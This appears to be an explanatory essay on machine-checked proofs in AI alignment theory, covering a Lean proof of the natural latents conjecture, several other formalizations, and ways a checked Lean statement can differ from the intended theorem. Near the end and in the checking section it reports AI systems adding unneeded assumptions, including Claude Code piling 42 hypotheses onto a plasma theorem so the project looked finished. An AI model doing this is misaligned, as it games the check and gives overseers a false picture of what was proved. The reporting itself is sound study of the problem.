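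Lean catches this kind of mistake. To use the approximation in a Lean proof, someone would have had to prove a bound on what it leaves out, and no such bound exists. The authors were careful, and had plotted their results and published every step, but nobody found the mistake until two people spent days on it.

### Ten months without a proof

The lemma was false, but the conjecture could still be true. While trying to repair the proof, Wentworth and Lorell proved a smaller lemma with help from a language model: imposing both redundancy conditions on a distribution, one after the other, introduces no more error than the sum of the errors from imposing each separately. They said this slightly raised their estimate of how useful such models were to them.

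At the end of October, Lorell also proved a bound on resampling by measuring errors with the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead of the KL divergence. The square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence is a true distance, unlike that of the KL divergence, so the geometric argument works. He wasn't sure whether they should adopt it, because changing the error measure changes what counts as a nearly natural latent, and making a proof easier is a poor reason to choose a measure. The original conjecture stayed open.

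*Alfred Harwood's Shortform* describes a different approach that Gillen and Harwood tried. The constant and copy latents exist for every X and Y, so some deterministic latent always has errors summing to at most the smallest of I(X;Y), H(X|Y) and H(Y|X). It would then be enough to show that no stochastic latent has errors summing to far below that minimum.

On January 8, 2026, Harwood and Gillen reported in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that they had nearly completed a proof for two fair bits, with a worst ratio of about 1.82. This ratio occurs when the flipping probability is near 0.11, just above the value in the example. They also ran tens of hours of automated searches over variables with two or three values and found no worse ratio.

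A commenter then showed that their approach could not work in general. Let X and Y be strings of 2k random bits that share their first k bits and are otherwise independent. The shared half is an exact natural latent, but all three quantities in the minimum equal k bits. A proof would therefore have to use structure inside X and Y, which is impossible if the latent only copies a whole variable or ignores both.

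Harwood and Gillen suggested that an automated prover might settle the problem within a year or two. It took seven months.

### The proof in Lean

Lorell spent about a month trying different ways of using language models to translate the mathematics into Lean and to find a proof. The theorem he published had C = 1771. He did not try to explain where the number came from, and he expected it to fall soon.

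Another researcher had recently spent two weeks on the same problem with Claude Fable, which claimed a similar result with a large constant. He didn't trust the result and asked for a Lean version. After another week, in which the model found and fixed flaws dozens of times, he gave up without knowing how much of the argument was correct. His attempt may have been as good as the successful one for much of the way, but he couldn't know that without a finished Lean proof.

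The new constant, 1771, isn't directly comparable with the old 9, because the 2025 claim bounded each error separately and the new theorem bounds their sum. Converting between the two forms changes the constant by at most a factor of three, so the new guarantee is much weaker either way. For two fair bits, either the constant latent or the copy always achieves 0.5 bits or less. The new theorem guarantees something better only if the stochastic errors sum to less than 0.0003 bits. In the example above, V's errors sum to 0.269 bits, so the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with errors of at most 476 bits, although X and Y contain fewer than two bits between them.

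A contributor soon used Fable to reduce the constant to 698, and a later contribution to Lorell's Lean repository reduced it to 96. With a constant of 96, the guarantee for two fair bits is useful when the stochastic errors are below about 0.005 bits. Further work has reduced the constant to below 7, which raises that threshold to about 0.07 bits.

People were also working out how small C could be. Lorell's experiments had repeatedly produced a worst ratio of about 1.838, close to Harwood and Gillen's 1.82, and he took this to be roughly the smallest possible C. A contributor doubted it and posted a separate repository with a lower bound of 1.948, and the lower bound is now above 2. The numerical searches had missed the worst cases, as they had with the resampling lemma.

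A commenter had Claude Opus 5 recheck the reduction to 698 from a clean copy of the code. It found no `sorry` and only Lean's three standard axioms. But it also noticed that the new number was in an intermediate theorem, while the main theorem that other files would import still had 1771. Lean had checked both theorems, so anyone who read "698" in the announcement and then used the main theorem would have got a correct result, but a weaker one than they expected.

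### Checking the statement

Some readers worried that the statement might be wrong. One remarked that an AI can easily prove something other than what its user intended, even when the proof is short. Another had a team of AI models compare the code with the theorem, and they found no problem. A third pointed out that a model reading AI-written text may start to process it in the same way as the model that wrote it. If so, agreement among several models is weaker evidence than agreement among people who worked separately.

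One researcher could offer better evidence because he had already written his own formal statement of the conjecture, without AI and before Lorell published. After the announcement, a small amount of "glue code", itself a Lean proof, derived his statement from Lorell's theorem. He then ran the result through Comparator, which checks that a proof proves exactly the statement in a trusted file.

The glue is useful because two correct formalizations can look different. One person might define the errors as KL divergences and another as conditional mutual information, and the glue would have to prove that these are equal. The researcher had also seen models add assumptions to make their work easier. If Lorell's version had contained an extra assumption, the derivation would have got stuck where that assumption was needed. Once the derivation was complete, the researcher could rely on the statement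 he had written himself, without having to read Lorell's definitions.

This is strong evidence that the statement is faithful. The remaining risk is that the researcher misstated the conjecture in his own file and Lorell's theorem happened to imply the misstatement. Others who read Lorell's statement and definitions also thought they were correct. But few theorems will already have a handwritten formal statement. This one did because the conjecture had been public for 16 months, had a bounty on it and could be stated with a few standard quantities.

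### Weak latents in place of strong ones

The original theorem concerns two observations. A contributor working mainly with GPT-5.6 soon had a Lean proof for any number of observations, with a constant that depends on their number. He read the formal statements and definitions and was satisfied with them, but later noticed that he had proved a bound for *weak* natural latents instead of the *strong* ones he had intended.

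A weak latent is one that people can still recover after losing any single observation. A strong latent is one that they can recover from any single observation alone, which is the condition *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* uses. For example, the bias of a die rolled 1,000 times is a weak latent but not a strong one, because any 999 rolls give almost the same estimate of the bias as all of them, but one roll gives very little information about it.

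With two observations, weak and strong latents are the same, because losing one observation leaves exactly one. The definition in the two-variable theorem could therefore be generalized to either kind, and both versions would agree with everything already proved. Lean reported no error, since the theorem about weak latents was true. The author had read the statement himself and missed the problem. He has since added proofs for strong latents and for every case in between.

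### A variant that turned out to be false

The contributor who extended Lorell's theorem to many observations was not entirely satisfied with the original. Because the original theorem adds the three errors together, a deterministic latent can do worse on one error and compensate by doing better on another. He wanted a G that mediates at least as well as V, with redundancy errors at most some constant times V's.

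Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample, which can be illustrated with the fair bit and its noisy copy. Suppose V reveals X with probability 0.01 and is otherwise blank. V then explains 1% of the dependence between X and Y, so its mediation error is 0.526 bits, slightly below the 0.531 of a constant latent. Its redundancy errors sum to 0.0047 bits. The new condition rules out a constant G, whose mediation error would be larger than V's. By the argument about the square, any other G has a redundancy error of at least 0.469 bits, about 100 times V's total. If V reveals X with probability one in a million, the ratio is about a million, so no constant factor can work.

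The counterexample doesn't contradict the theorem that Lorell proved, because V's three errors add up to 0.530 bits and a plain copy of X does better than that. It also doesn't rule out every version of what the contributor wanted. If G may mediate slightly worse than V, by some fixed amount, the constant latent becomes acceptable again once V is blank often enough. The model also identified why the contributor's version fails: a random latent can use one rule some of the time and another the rest of the time, but a function is limited to one rule. The contributor accepted that his version was false and began looking at a weaker one.

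This argument was in ordinary prose, and anyone who knows what the three errors mean can check it in a few minutes. It explains why the sum appears in the theorem, which the 1771 proof had established with certainty but not explained.

### What the researchers learned

The conjecture is true, so anyone who finds a sufficiently good stochastic latent can now rely on the existence of a deterministic one, as Wentworth and Lorell had hoped to do in 2025. With the original constant, the stochastic latent had to be so good that the result mattered mainly in principle. The later constants make the result more practical.

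They did not learn why the conjecture is true. A commenter asked Lorell why such a simple statement had been so hard to prove, and suggested that either the field lacks some theory in which the proof would be short or the conjecture itself is unnatural. Lorell had no idea. He had not gone through the proof carefully, and saw being able to skip this as both a drawback and an attraction of working in Lean. He also wanted a constructive proof, because a guarantee that a good G exists doesn't provide a practical way to find it.

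The mistaken 2025 proof had been more informative in some respects. It was not constructive either, but readers could follow the steps and ask about them. One reader described a case in which temperature affects both whether a mirror fogs and whether someone gets goose pimples, and learned that the deterministic latent would probably be, roughly, whether the temperature is one at which the mirror fogs. The mistake Gillen and Harwood found was outside the part of the proof about merging values. But a readable proof can give people a false sense of understanding, and much of what readers learned from this one about resampling was wrong.

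Several researchers hoped that proofs with smaller constants would help them understand the theorem. If the best possible value is about 2, a proof that gets 500 can use loose bounds at nearly every step, and its steps may have little to do with why the theorem holds. A proof that gets close to the best value has to follow the structure of the problem more closely. The researcher who had given up on Fable's attempt said he would spend as long as it took to understand a proof with a small constant.

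The contributor who extended the theorem to many observations used a great many tokens but little of his own time. He said he didn't think the problem was particularly important compared with much of the other work to be done on natural latents. It was easy to give to a model because it had a precise statement and a number to reduce.

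## What other theory relevant to alignment has been machine-checked?

In November 2026, three months after the natural latents proof, AI settled another open question in alignment theory, again with a proof in Lean. *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (Mayer, 2026) presents the result, which answers a question Vanessa Kosoy asked in July about two ways of describing a sequence of letters. Mayer and Kosoy both work at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, where Kosoy is developing a learning theory meant to support alignment.

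### Predictors with proved mistake bounds

*Stringological sequence prediction II* (Kosoy, 2026) studies programs that read a sequence one symbol at a time and guess the next. Kosoy wants such a program to run efficiently, have a proved limit on its mistakes, and work on a wide variety of sequences. Existing methods usually have only two of these properties. Solomonoff induction, the ideal predictor that AIXI uses, eventually does as well as any computable predictor, but no computer can run it. Deep learning runs efficiently and predicts many kinds of data well, but nobody has proved strong limits on its mistakes.

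The work is a response to this gap between theory and practical algorithms, which *Stringological sequence prediction I*, a post announcing the first paper in the series, calls the most serious criticism of agent foundations. Until then, the models in Kosoy's agenda were either very simple or, like AIXI, impossible to compute. The post's most ambitious hope is a way of building AI without deep learning, and a more modest one is a toy model of an agent that is more realistic than AIXI. When a reader asked how well one of the first paper's algorithms predicts text, Kosoy replied that she hadn't tried it in practice, and that the setting without randomness is "just a toy model".

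Kosoy's bounds depend on how complicated the sequence is, which she measures by the size of its shortest description of some restricted kind. Mayer's paper compares two of these kinds of description.

A *zipline program* builds a word by interleaving shorter ones. Its only operation, zip, takes one letter from each word in turn and stops at the first missing letter, so zipping abc with AB gives aAbBc. Mayer's example builds aaabbbb in three steps:

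1. Zip the letters a, b and b to get abb.
2. Zip abb with itself to get aabbbb.
3. Zip aabbbb with abb to get aaabbbb.

The size of a program is the number of ingredients, counting repeats, which here is 3 + 2 + 2 = 7.

An *arithmetic repetition system* describes a word by giving some letters outright and copying the rest from earlier positions. Each of its equations copies letters from one evenly spaced set of positions to another. If positions are numbered from 0, one system for aaabbbb gives an a at position 0 and a b at position 3. One equation copies positions 0 and 1 to positions 1 and 2, and another copies positions 3, 4 and 5 to positions 4, 5 and 6. The system's size is four, counting the two given letters and the two equations.

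Kosoy's predictor for repetition systems runs in polynomial time and makes at most a constant times m log n mistakes on a word of length n whose smallest repetition system has size m. No known polynomial-time predictor has a comparable guarantee for zipline programs. Kosoy's would have one if a word's smallest repetition system were never larger than its smallest zipline program by more than some power of log n.

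Kosoy proved that the factor is at most about n^(1/3) and asked whether this was the best possible bound. Mayer found that the optimal exponent is 1/4. The factor is never more than 2n^(1/4), and for any exponent c below 1/4, every sufficiently large length n has some words whose factor exceeds n^c. For a word of a million letters, the upper bound on the factor falls from about 254 to about 63. But any fixed positive power of n eventually outgrows every power of log n, so the existing predictor's guarantee does not carry over in the way Kosoy needed, though a different predictor might still work.

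### Where the exponent comes from

The example shows why copying can be more expensive than interleaving. The program uses abb three times, and the three copies, here called P, Q and R, end up at different spacings:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | a | a | a | b | b | b | b |
| Copy of abb | P | Q | R | Q | P | Q | R |
| Letter of that copy | 1st | 1st | 1st | 2nd | 2nd | 3rd | 2nd |

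P's first letter comes before Q's, but Q's second letter comes before P's. Because letters can only be copied forwards, no single equation can produce all of Q from P, or all of P from Q. Each time the order switches, more equations can be required. In what Kosoy calls a *synchronous* program, all copies of a piece have the same spacing, so the order never switches, and a repetition system need not be larger than the program. *Stringological sequence prediction III* (2026) restricts the programs further, which makes them less expressive but prediction more efficient.

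In general, a copy with wider spacing can lead only near its beginning, before about its √n-th letter. The proof of the upper bound therefore treats early and late letters differently. It pays for early letters one at a time, and for late letters by the stretch. If μ sets the boundary between early and late, and the program has size m, the repetition system has size of order

(μ + √n/μ) · m.

A larger μ makes the first term larger and the second smaller. The best choice is about n^(1/4), where the two are equal.

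The lower bound uses programs in which each of many pieces appears H times and each copy leads in turn. Random bits fill the stretches where each copy leads, so no equation can copy many of these stretches at once. The repetition system must therefore be about H times as large as the program. These programs have length n of about H⁴, so H is about n^(1/4).

### Who did what in Mayer's paper

AI systems found the constructions and proofs. Mayer used Anthropic's Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5, and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6 Astra. Codex first showed that the factor must sometimes reach n^(1/6), then found an upper bound of n^(1/4), up to a logarithmic factor. Claude Opus raised the lower bound to match. In later rounds, it found the paper's simpler upper-bound proof and the form of its construction. Mayer started, stopped and redirected these rounds. He asked for a better exponent, simpler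 proofs and a different construction, and chose which proofs to use.

His working rules required the other company's model to review each system's work blind, with a one-in-ten chance of an independent audit as well. Codex also ran four full audits of the paper. Three found errors, which the systems corrected and rechecked. The fourth found a minor issue that a change to the formalization had made irrelevant. Review across model families was useful, but one round was clearly not enough.

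Claude agents wrote the Lean code. It uses only Lean's standard axioms and covers every numbered definition, statement and proof step in the paper's own argument, except for some comparisons with other measures of complexity, which rest on results from earlier papers. Most of those results are not formalized, so the code assumes them as hypotheses wherever it uses them.

Codex compared all the Lean statements with the text. Mayer did the same for the main definitions and the statements of the upper bound, the lower bound and the optimal exponent. He also read the main text in full and followed the arguments in the appendices, checking some in detail, and found a missing step about synchronous programs.

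He therefore read only the small part of the formal code that gives the main results their meaning. He could compare the formal definitions with the ones Kosoy had already published. They use only words, whole numbers and finite graphs, so they are easier to compare than a new definition of an agent would be. The comparison still takes some care, because a reader has to notice that Kosoy's r(a + t) + i, where i is less than r, and Mayer's σ + τt describe the same sequences of evenly spaced positions.

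### How many attention heads does a function need?

Nobody uses the algorithm in Mayer's theorem yet, but *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues, October 2026) proves theorems about multi-head attention, a component of current language models. An attention head takes a weighted average of information from different positions in a text, with weights that depend on the content at those positions. A transformer, the usual design for a language model, has many heads in each layer and adds their outputs.

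The question was how many attention heads a single layer needs to compute a given yes-or-no function of n bits. It came from a small transformer that other researchers had trained to do modular addition. Parity (whether a number is odd or even) was hard to read from any one head's output but almost perfectly readable from the heads together. The researchers wanted to know whether one head couldn't represent parity or the model had merely learned to spread it across heads.

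Their first theorem replaces the model's weight matrices with a formula. A model with H heads gives each input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) a score and answers yes if the score is positive. The possible scores are exactly the functions

S(x) = c + Σₕ (Aₕ·x + bₕ) / (Cₕ·x + dₕ),

with one fraction for each head. Every denominator must be positive on all inputs, and the entries of each Cₕ must be all positive, all negative or all zero. If they are all zero, the entries of Aₕ must obey the same rule.

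The formula is so simple because the inputs are bits. Before normalization, a head gives position i a weight of the form ρᵢα^(xᵢ), where α is the same at every position. Since xᵢ is 0 or 1, this equals ρᵢ(1 + (α − 1)xᵢ), which is linear in xᵢ. The denominator is the sum of these weights, so it is linear too. The numerator multiplies the weights by the values the head reads, which could produce terms in xᵢ², but these equal xᵢ, so the numerator is also linear. The shared α explains the rule about signs. Conversely, any sum of this form is the score of some sufficiently wide model.

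Another theorem gives the exact number of heads for symmetric functions, whose answer depends only on how many of the bits are 1. As that number rises from 0 to n, one counts how often the answer changes:

| Function | Answers as the number of 1s rises | Heads needed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three bits | no, no, yes, yes | 1 |
| Exactly two of four bits are 1 | no, no, yes, no, no | 2 |
| Parity of three bits | even, odd, even, odd | 3 |

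Parity of n bits needs n heads, so a single head cannot represent it for more than one bit. With H heads, multiplying the score by all its denominators gives a polynomial of degree at most H with the same signs. A 1994 theorem gives the minimum degree this polynomial must have, which proves that fewer heads are never enough. For functions that aren't symmetric, the minimum degree can underestimate the number of heads needed. The paper gives a function of ten bits that needs more than two heads, even though a polynomial of degree 2 is enough to represent its signs.

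Two other groups obtained overlapping results at about the same time. One found the same count for symmetric functions in a model whose heads cannot distinguish positions.

### One run, and the people around it

A single agent running GPT-5.6 Sol derived the main theorems in about nine and a half hours, without web access or any human input after the first prompt. It had found them in an earlier run, which it could not see during this one. It kept a list of thirteen approaches and tested its conjectures on small cases. It repeated an incorrect explanation before correcting it, and withdrew a new bound it had proposed because an existing bound was stronger.

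The ten-bit function came from a separate search, which the researchers started because neither run had produced such an example. The agent found a 128-bit example in under seven minutes. The researchers then asked for smaller examples with proofs that would be easy to formalize.

The agent did all this research in ordinary mathematics. The researchers asked for a Lean version afterwards, and the agent wrote one in 22 minutes, much less time than it had spent finding the theorems. People then chose which theorems to keep, improved the names and documentation, and made better use of Mathlib.

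A Lean expert compared each formal statement with the English claim, checking its meaning, assumptions and scope. The researchers did not use Comparator, but suggested it for future work. Before the run, they had also spent considerable effort specifying the model and the question. The agent chose its own approach, including the formula with fractions, but people had defined what counted as a head and what it meant to represent a function. The theorems cover what one attention-only layer *can* represent, not what a trained model has learned.

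### Trusting a successor's proofs

Work of this kind began before language models could write proofs. Kumar (2017) wrote in slides that proofs about AI were premature because nobody had a clear specification of what to prove. He thought formal methods could already help with one question, how a system can trust a more powerful reasoner. He had begun working on this two years earlier with Benya Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

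They used HOL4, a proof assistant based on higher-order logic (HOL). One of their examples is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an updated version. Before installing an update, it requires a proof that the update is safe. To verify the operating system, one must be able to infer from the existence of such a proof that the update is safe. This requires a reflection principle, which states that if φ is provable, then φ is true.

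If φ is a false statement such as 0 = 1, the principle implies that φ is not provable, and so that the system is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of sufficient strength can prove this about itself. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) therefore worked in an "outer" HOL and described an "inner" copy inside it. They gave the outer system an extra assumption, that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an infinite size too large to reach from smaller sets by combining them or by taking all their subsets. With a set that large, the outer system can build a model of the inner one. Anything provable in the inner system is true in that model, and their software proves that the statement means the same in the outer system.

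This works only once, because the inner system lacks the extra assumption and cannot use the same reasoning about the next update. To repeat it, Fallenstein and Kumar added a counter. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v and the versions it permits behave safely for t updates, and let L(t) say, roughly, that there are t nested inaccessible cardinals. For each version v, they proved:

if the inner system proves "for all t, L(t) implies Safe(t, v)", then for all t, L(t + 1) implies Safe(t, v).

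Trusting a proof about the next version uses up one cardinal, but it also leaves one fewer update to cover, so the remaining cardinals are still enough. We must still assume L(t) for every t at the start. If a Mahlo cardinal exists, which is a stronger assumption from set theory, then there is a model in which L(t) holds for every t.

The software took about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of proof script. MIRI explained in its announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), that theory alone can give researchers a poor sense of where the engineering difficulties are. Fallenstein and Kumar ran into difficulties that earlier theory had not made obvious. The main one came from HOL's polymorphism, which lets one definition apply to many types of object. Their theorem works for any safety property of the right form, but they didn't verify an actual self-replacing system. They left that, and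 toy models of agents that reason this way, for later.

### Löb's theorem in proof assistants

Löb's theorem, which makes the agent in the five-and-ten problem take the five, follows in a few lines from standard facts about provability. Suppose one can prove □P → P, where □ again means "it is provable that". By Gödel's method of self-reference, there is a sentence ψ that is provably equivalent to □ψ → P. Then:

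1. Since ψ implies □ψ → P, a proof of ψ would yield a proof of □ψ → P. So □ψ implies □□ψ → □P.
2. Whatever is provable is provably provable, so □ψ implies □□ψ. Together with step 1, □ψ implies □P.
3. By the starting assumption, □P implies P, so □ψ implies P.
4. Step 3 is exactly what ψ says, so it is a proof of ψ. This makes □ψ provable, and by step 3, P is provable too.

A proof assistant can check these steps easily. It is much harder to show that provability in an actual formal system obeys the rules those steps use, because one has to represent the system's formulas and proofs as objects inside the system. Lawrence Paulson did this in the proof assistant Isabelle for his machine-checked proof of both of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, published in 2014. The second theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which P is false.

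In 2016, Fallenstein, Jason Gross and Jack Gallagher formalized several versions of Löb's theorem in Agda, a proof assistant that, like Lean, treats proofs as programs. Provability logic treats □ as a basic symbol with its own rules. In 2021, Marco Maggesi and Cosimo Perini Brogi published a proof in HOL Light, another proof assistant, that these rules are complete, meaning that any formula that holds in all the logic's finite models follows from them. Agent foundations researchers use this logic to study programs that reason about each other's source code. To formalize the five-and-ten problem, someone would still have to add the agent and its universe.

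### A debate protocol in Lean

Geoffrey Irving, who now leads Resolution, formalized a result about AI debate in November 2023. In the original 2018 theory, two debaters with unlimited computing power, which no real AI system has, argue before a judge who can do only a modest amount of computation. If both play optimally, they can convince the judge of the correct answer to any problem solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it directly would take exponentially long.

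Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols in which the honest debater can win using polynomial computation, even against an opponent who uses exponentially more. The protocols also cover systems that behave randomly. The Lean code, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, proves that the main protocol for random systems is correct.

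In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) called the theorem fairly simple and the paper a "baby step", and said the exercise had helped him learn Lean 4. The code also contains a reusable definition of random computations that can query several oracles, which are outside sources of answers and stand for human judgement in the paper. Resolution could build on this definition in its work on debate, although real people's answers are less consistent than an oracle's.

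### What the libraries lack

Researchers have also used Lean to formalize some learning theory, the mathematics of when success on training data carries over to new data. Joseph Tassarotti and colleagues proved in Lean that a program can learn decision stumps, which classify a number by whether it is above or below a threshold, from a limited number of examples. The proof looks simple on paper, but formalizing it required handling subtleties about probability that a written proof can skip. In 2025 Sho Sonoda and colleagues formalized a more general bound on the gap between errors on training data and errors on new data. The bound uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random noise.

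Less game theory has been formalized. *lunatic at large's shortform* reports almost none in Mathlib and only scattered attempts elsewhere. Anyone who wants an AI to prove theorems about bargaining or cooperation may first have to supply and check the basic definitions.

No published formalization has come to light for three of the larger theories in agent foundations, though an unadvertised one could exist:

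- *Logical induction* assigns probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It requires that no efficient trader betting against these probabilities can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A formal version would need a usable theory of efficient computation.
- *Cartesian frames* describe an agent by a table. Each row is something the agent could do, each column is a way the environment could be, and each entry is the resulting world. This would be easy to define in Lean, as two types and a function.
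- *Infra-Bayesianism*, developed by Kosoy and Alexander Appel, concerns agents that consider a whole set of probability distributions and plan for the worst of them. Mathlib already has much of the measure theory it would need.

People who formalized results by hand usually wrote both the definitions and the proofs in Lean or HOL, so they knew what they were trying to state. When AI writes the proofs, checking that the formal statement matches the intended claim becomes a separate job.

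| Result | Who wrote the definitions | Who wrote the proofs | Who checked the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zipline exponent of 1/4 (Lean, 2026) | Kosoy, on paper; Claude agents, in Lean | Codex and Claude Opus found them; Claude agents put them into Lean | Codex; Mayer for the main results |
| Attention heads (Lean, 2026) | Viswanathan and colleagues, on paper; GPT-5.6 Sol, in Lean | GPT-5.6 Sol | A Lean expert |
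| Natural latents (Lean, 2026) | Wentworth and Lorell, on paper | Language models directed by Lorell | A researcher with his own formal statement |
| Reflection (HOL4, 2015) | Fallenstein and Kumar, building on earlier formalizations of HOL | The same two, with software they wrote | The same two |
| Versions of Löb's theorem (Agda, 2016) | Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein | The same three | The same three |
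| Debate protocol (Lean, 2023) | Brown-Cohen and colleagues, on paper; Irving, in Lean | Irving | Irving, as co-author of the written theorem |

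## How can a checked statement differ from the theorem people meant?

The translation mistakes that the kernel doesn't catch leave the statement true, unlike the slip in Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which made it false. Most of these mistakes also make the statement easier to prove. An AI that keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it can make one without trying to cheat.

### Too many hypotheses

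Each hypothesis limits the cases a theorem covers. If two hypotheses contradict each other, the theorem covers no cases, and Lean will accept any conclusion:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem agent_defers (u : ℕ → ℝ) (best : ℕ) (Defers : Prop)
    (h₁ : ∀ a, u a < u (a + 1))
    (h₂ : ∀ a, u a ≤ u best) : Defers :=
  absurd (h₁ best) (not_lt.mpr (h₂ (best + 1)))
```

The natural numbers stand for an agent's possible actions, and `u` gives the utility of each. Under hypothesis `h₁`, every action is worse than the next one. Under `h₂`, the action `best` is at least as good as all the others. Each assumption is reasonable on its own, but they contradict each other because no action can be best if there is always a better one. `Defers` can be any claim, such as that the agent defers to its overseers, and the opposite claim has the same one-line proof. In a longer theorem, the contradiction may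 depend on a dozen hypotheses and the definitions behind them, so a reader could easily miss it.

An extra hypothesis can also be consistent with the others but assume what the proof should have established. Suppose a paper proves that a training method produces honest agents, and the Lean version also assumes that every agent with a low training error is honest. That assumption may be the hard part of the proof. In the extreme case, the extra hypothesis is the conclusion itself. The command `#print axioms` does not detect this, because it lists axioms and any use of `sorry` but not a theorem's own hypotheses.

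### Definitions, quantifiers and special cases

A small slip in a definition can make a claim trivial. Suppose researchers call an agent obedient if, whenever someone tells it to stop, it is off at that moment or at some later one. Here is that definition, followed by one that looks like a harmless rearrangement:

```lean
def Obedient (told off : ℕ → Prop) : Prop :=
  ∀ t, told t → ∃ s ≥ t, off s

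def LooselyObedient (told off : ℕ → Prop) : Prop :=
  ∀ t, ∃ s ≥ t, told s → off s
```

`LooselyObedient` requires only that "if told to stop, then off" holds at some later time s. This condition is true at any moment when nobody is telling the agent to stop. An agent that ignores every order and never switches off is therefore loosely obedient, unless people eventually start ordering it to stop at every step.

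The order of "for every" and "there is" matters too. In rock-paper-scissors, for every move there is one that beats it, but there is no move that beats every other. The natural latents conjecture requires a single number C that works for every distribution. If a Lean version put "for every distribution" before "there is a C", C could depend on the distribution, and it could be the ratio of the deterministic errors to the stochastic ones. Only the case with zero stochastic errors would need a real proof, and Wentworth and Lorell already had an easy one.

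A Lean statement may also cover only part of what the paper does, such as two-player games when the paper allows any number of players. A reader who checks the statement against familiar cases may miss the difference, just as weak and strong natural latents look the same with two observations.

### How a gamble with infinite expected value becomes worthless

In Lean, a function has to return a value for every input of the right type. Mathlib therefore gives default values to expressions that have no value in ordinary mathematics. For example, 1/0 and any divergent infinite sum both equal 0. This keeps formulas short, because sums don't need a proof of convergence attached. Mathlib puts the conditions in its theorems instead, so adding two infinite sums term by term requires a proof that both converge. But nothing forces the author of a new definition to include such a condition.

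The St Petersburg gamble, an old puzzle in decision theory, shows what can go wrong. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss k, the player wins 2ᵏ. The probability of this is 2⁻ᵏ, so each possible value of k contributes 2⁻ᵏ · 2ᵏ = 1 to the expected winnings. The total is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. In the code below, prizes count directly as utility, and k + 1 replaces k because Lean's natural numbers start at 0:

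```lean
import Mathlib
noncomputable section

def expectedUtility (p u : ℕ → ℝ) : ℝ := ∑' k, p k * u k

def chance (k : ℕ) : ℝ := (1 / 2) ^ (k + 1)
def prize (k : ℕ) : ℝ := 2 ^ (k + 1)

theorem sure_payoff_is_better : expectedUtility chance prize < 1 := by
  have each_term : ∀ k, chance k * prize k = 1 := by
    intro k
    rw [chance, prize, ← mul_pow]
    norm_num
  simp [expectedUtility, each_term, tsum_const]
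```

In Mathlib, `∑'` denotes an infinite sum. The proof first shows that every term is 1. The sum therefore diverges, so Mathlib gives it the value 0, which is less than 1. Lean therefore accepts the proof that a sure payoff of 1 beats the St Petersburg gamble.

If the game ends after a million tosses, and pays nothing when none of them is heads, its expected utility is a million by the same definition. Removing the limit never lowers the payout, but it reduces the gamble's value from a million to 0. The definition is just as wrong about losses. A gamble that *costs* the player 2ᵏ with probability 2⁻ᵏ also gets the value 0, so an agent that maximizes `expectedUtility` would choose it over a certain loss of 1. Someone who read only the English summary, that the agent prefers a safe payoff to a wild gamble, might mistake the theorem for a safety result.

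To repair the definition, one can make convergence part of what it means to be a gamble:

```lean
structure Gamble where
  p : ℕ → ℝ
  u : ℕ → ℝ
  p_nonneg : ∀ k, 0 ≤ p k
  p_total : HasSum p 1
  converges : Summable fun k => p k * u k

def Gamble.value (g : Gamble) : ℝ := ∑' k, g.p k * g.u k
```

Anyone who constructs a `Gamble` must now prove that its expected utility converges. Nobody can do this for the St Petersburg gamble, so the false comparison is no longer possible. The new version also requires the probabilities to be nonnegative and add up to 1, which the original did not.

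If the written theory allows infinite values, this repair excludes too much. Utilities could instead range from 0 to infinity, using a Mathlib number type in which every sum has a value. The St Petersburg gamble would then be worth infinity, more than any finite payoff. But that type has no negative numbers, so it cannot represent losses. The right repair depends on the written theorem's assumptions about unbounded utilities. If those aren't stated, the translator should ask.

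A similar problem can occur with KL divergence in information theory. The KL divergence of a distribution p from a distribution q is the sum of p·log(p/q) over all outcomes, and it should be infinite if q rules out something that p allows. Suppose p is certain of heads and q is certain of tails. For real numbers, Mathlib defines both 1/0 and log 0 as 0, so the term for heads, 1·log(1/0), is 0. The term for tails is also 0, so the divergence is 0, as if the two distributions were identical. Mathlib's own definition of KL divergence avoids this by allowing infinity as a value, but an AI that writes out the textbook formula itself may not.

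### A plasma theorem with 42 hypotheses

Vasily Ilin, a co-founder of the University of Washington Math AI Lab, kept a public record of mistakes like these while AI formalized a theorem about plasma. The theorem is about a charged gas in a box whose opposite faces are joined. If the gas is in a steady state, its particles have the same bell-shaped distribution of velocities everywhere, the electric field is zero and the magnetic field is constant. The written proof is in an appendix to *A Neural Score-Based Particle Method for the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau System* (2026). Google's Gemini DeepThink produced the original argument, Anthropic's Claude Code wrote the Lean code, and Aristotle, an automated prover from the company Harmonic, proved many of the lemmas. Ilin reports in *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026) that he supervised for about 50 hours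 over ten days and wrote no code.

The most persistent problem was what Ilin calls hypothesis creep. Instead of proving difficult lemmas, Claude Code tended to add them to the main theorem as hypotheses. Within four days the theorem had 42 hypotheses. The code compiled and few `sorry`s remained, so by the usual measures the project was going well. Ilin complained repeatedly, and eventually wrote into the agent's standing instructions that a gap marked with `sorry` was better than an unnecessary hypothesis. A command can at least detect a `sorry`.

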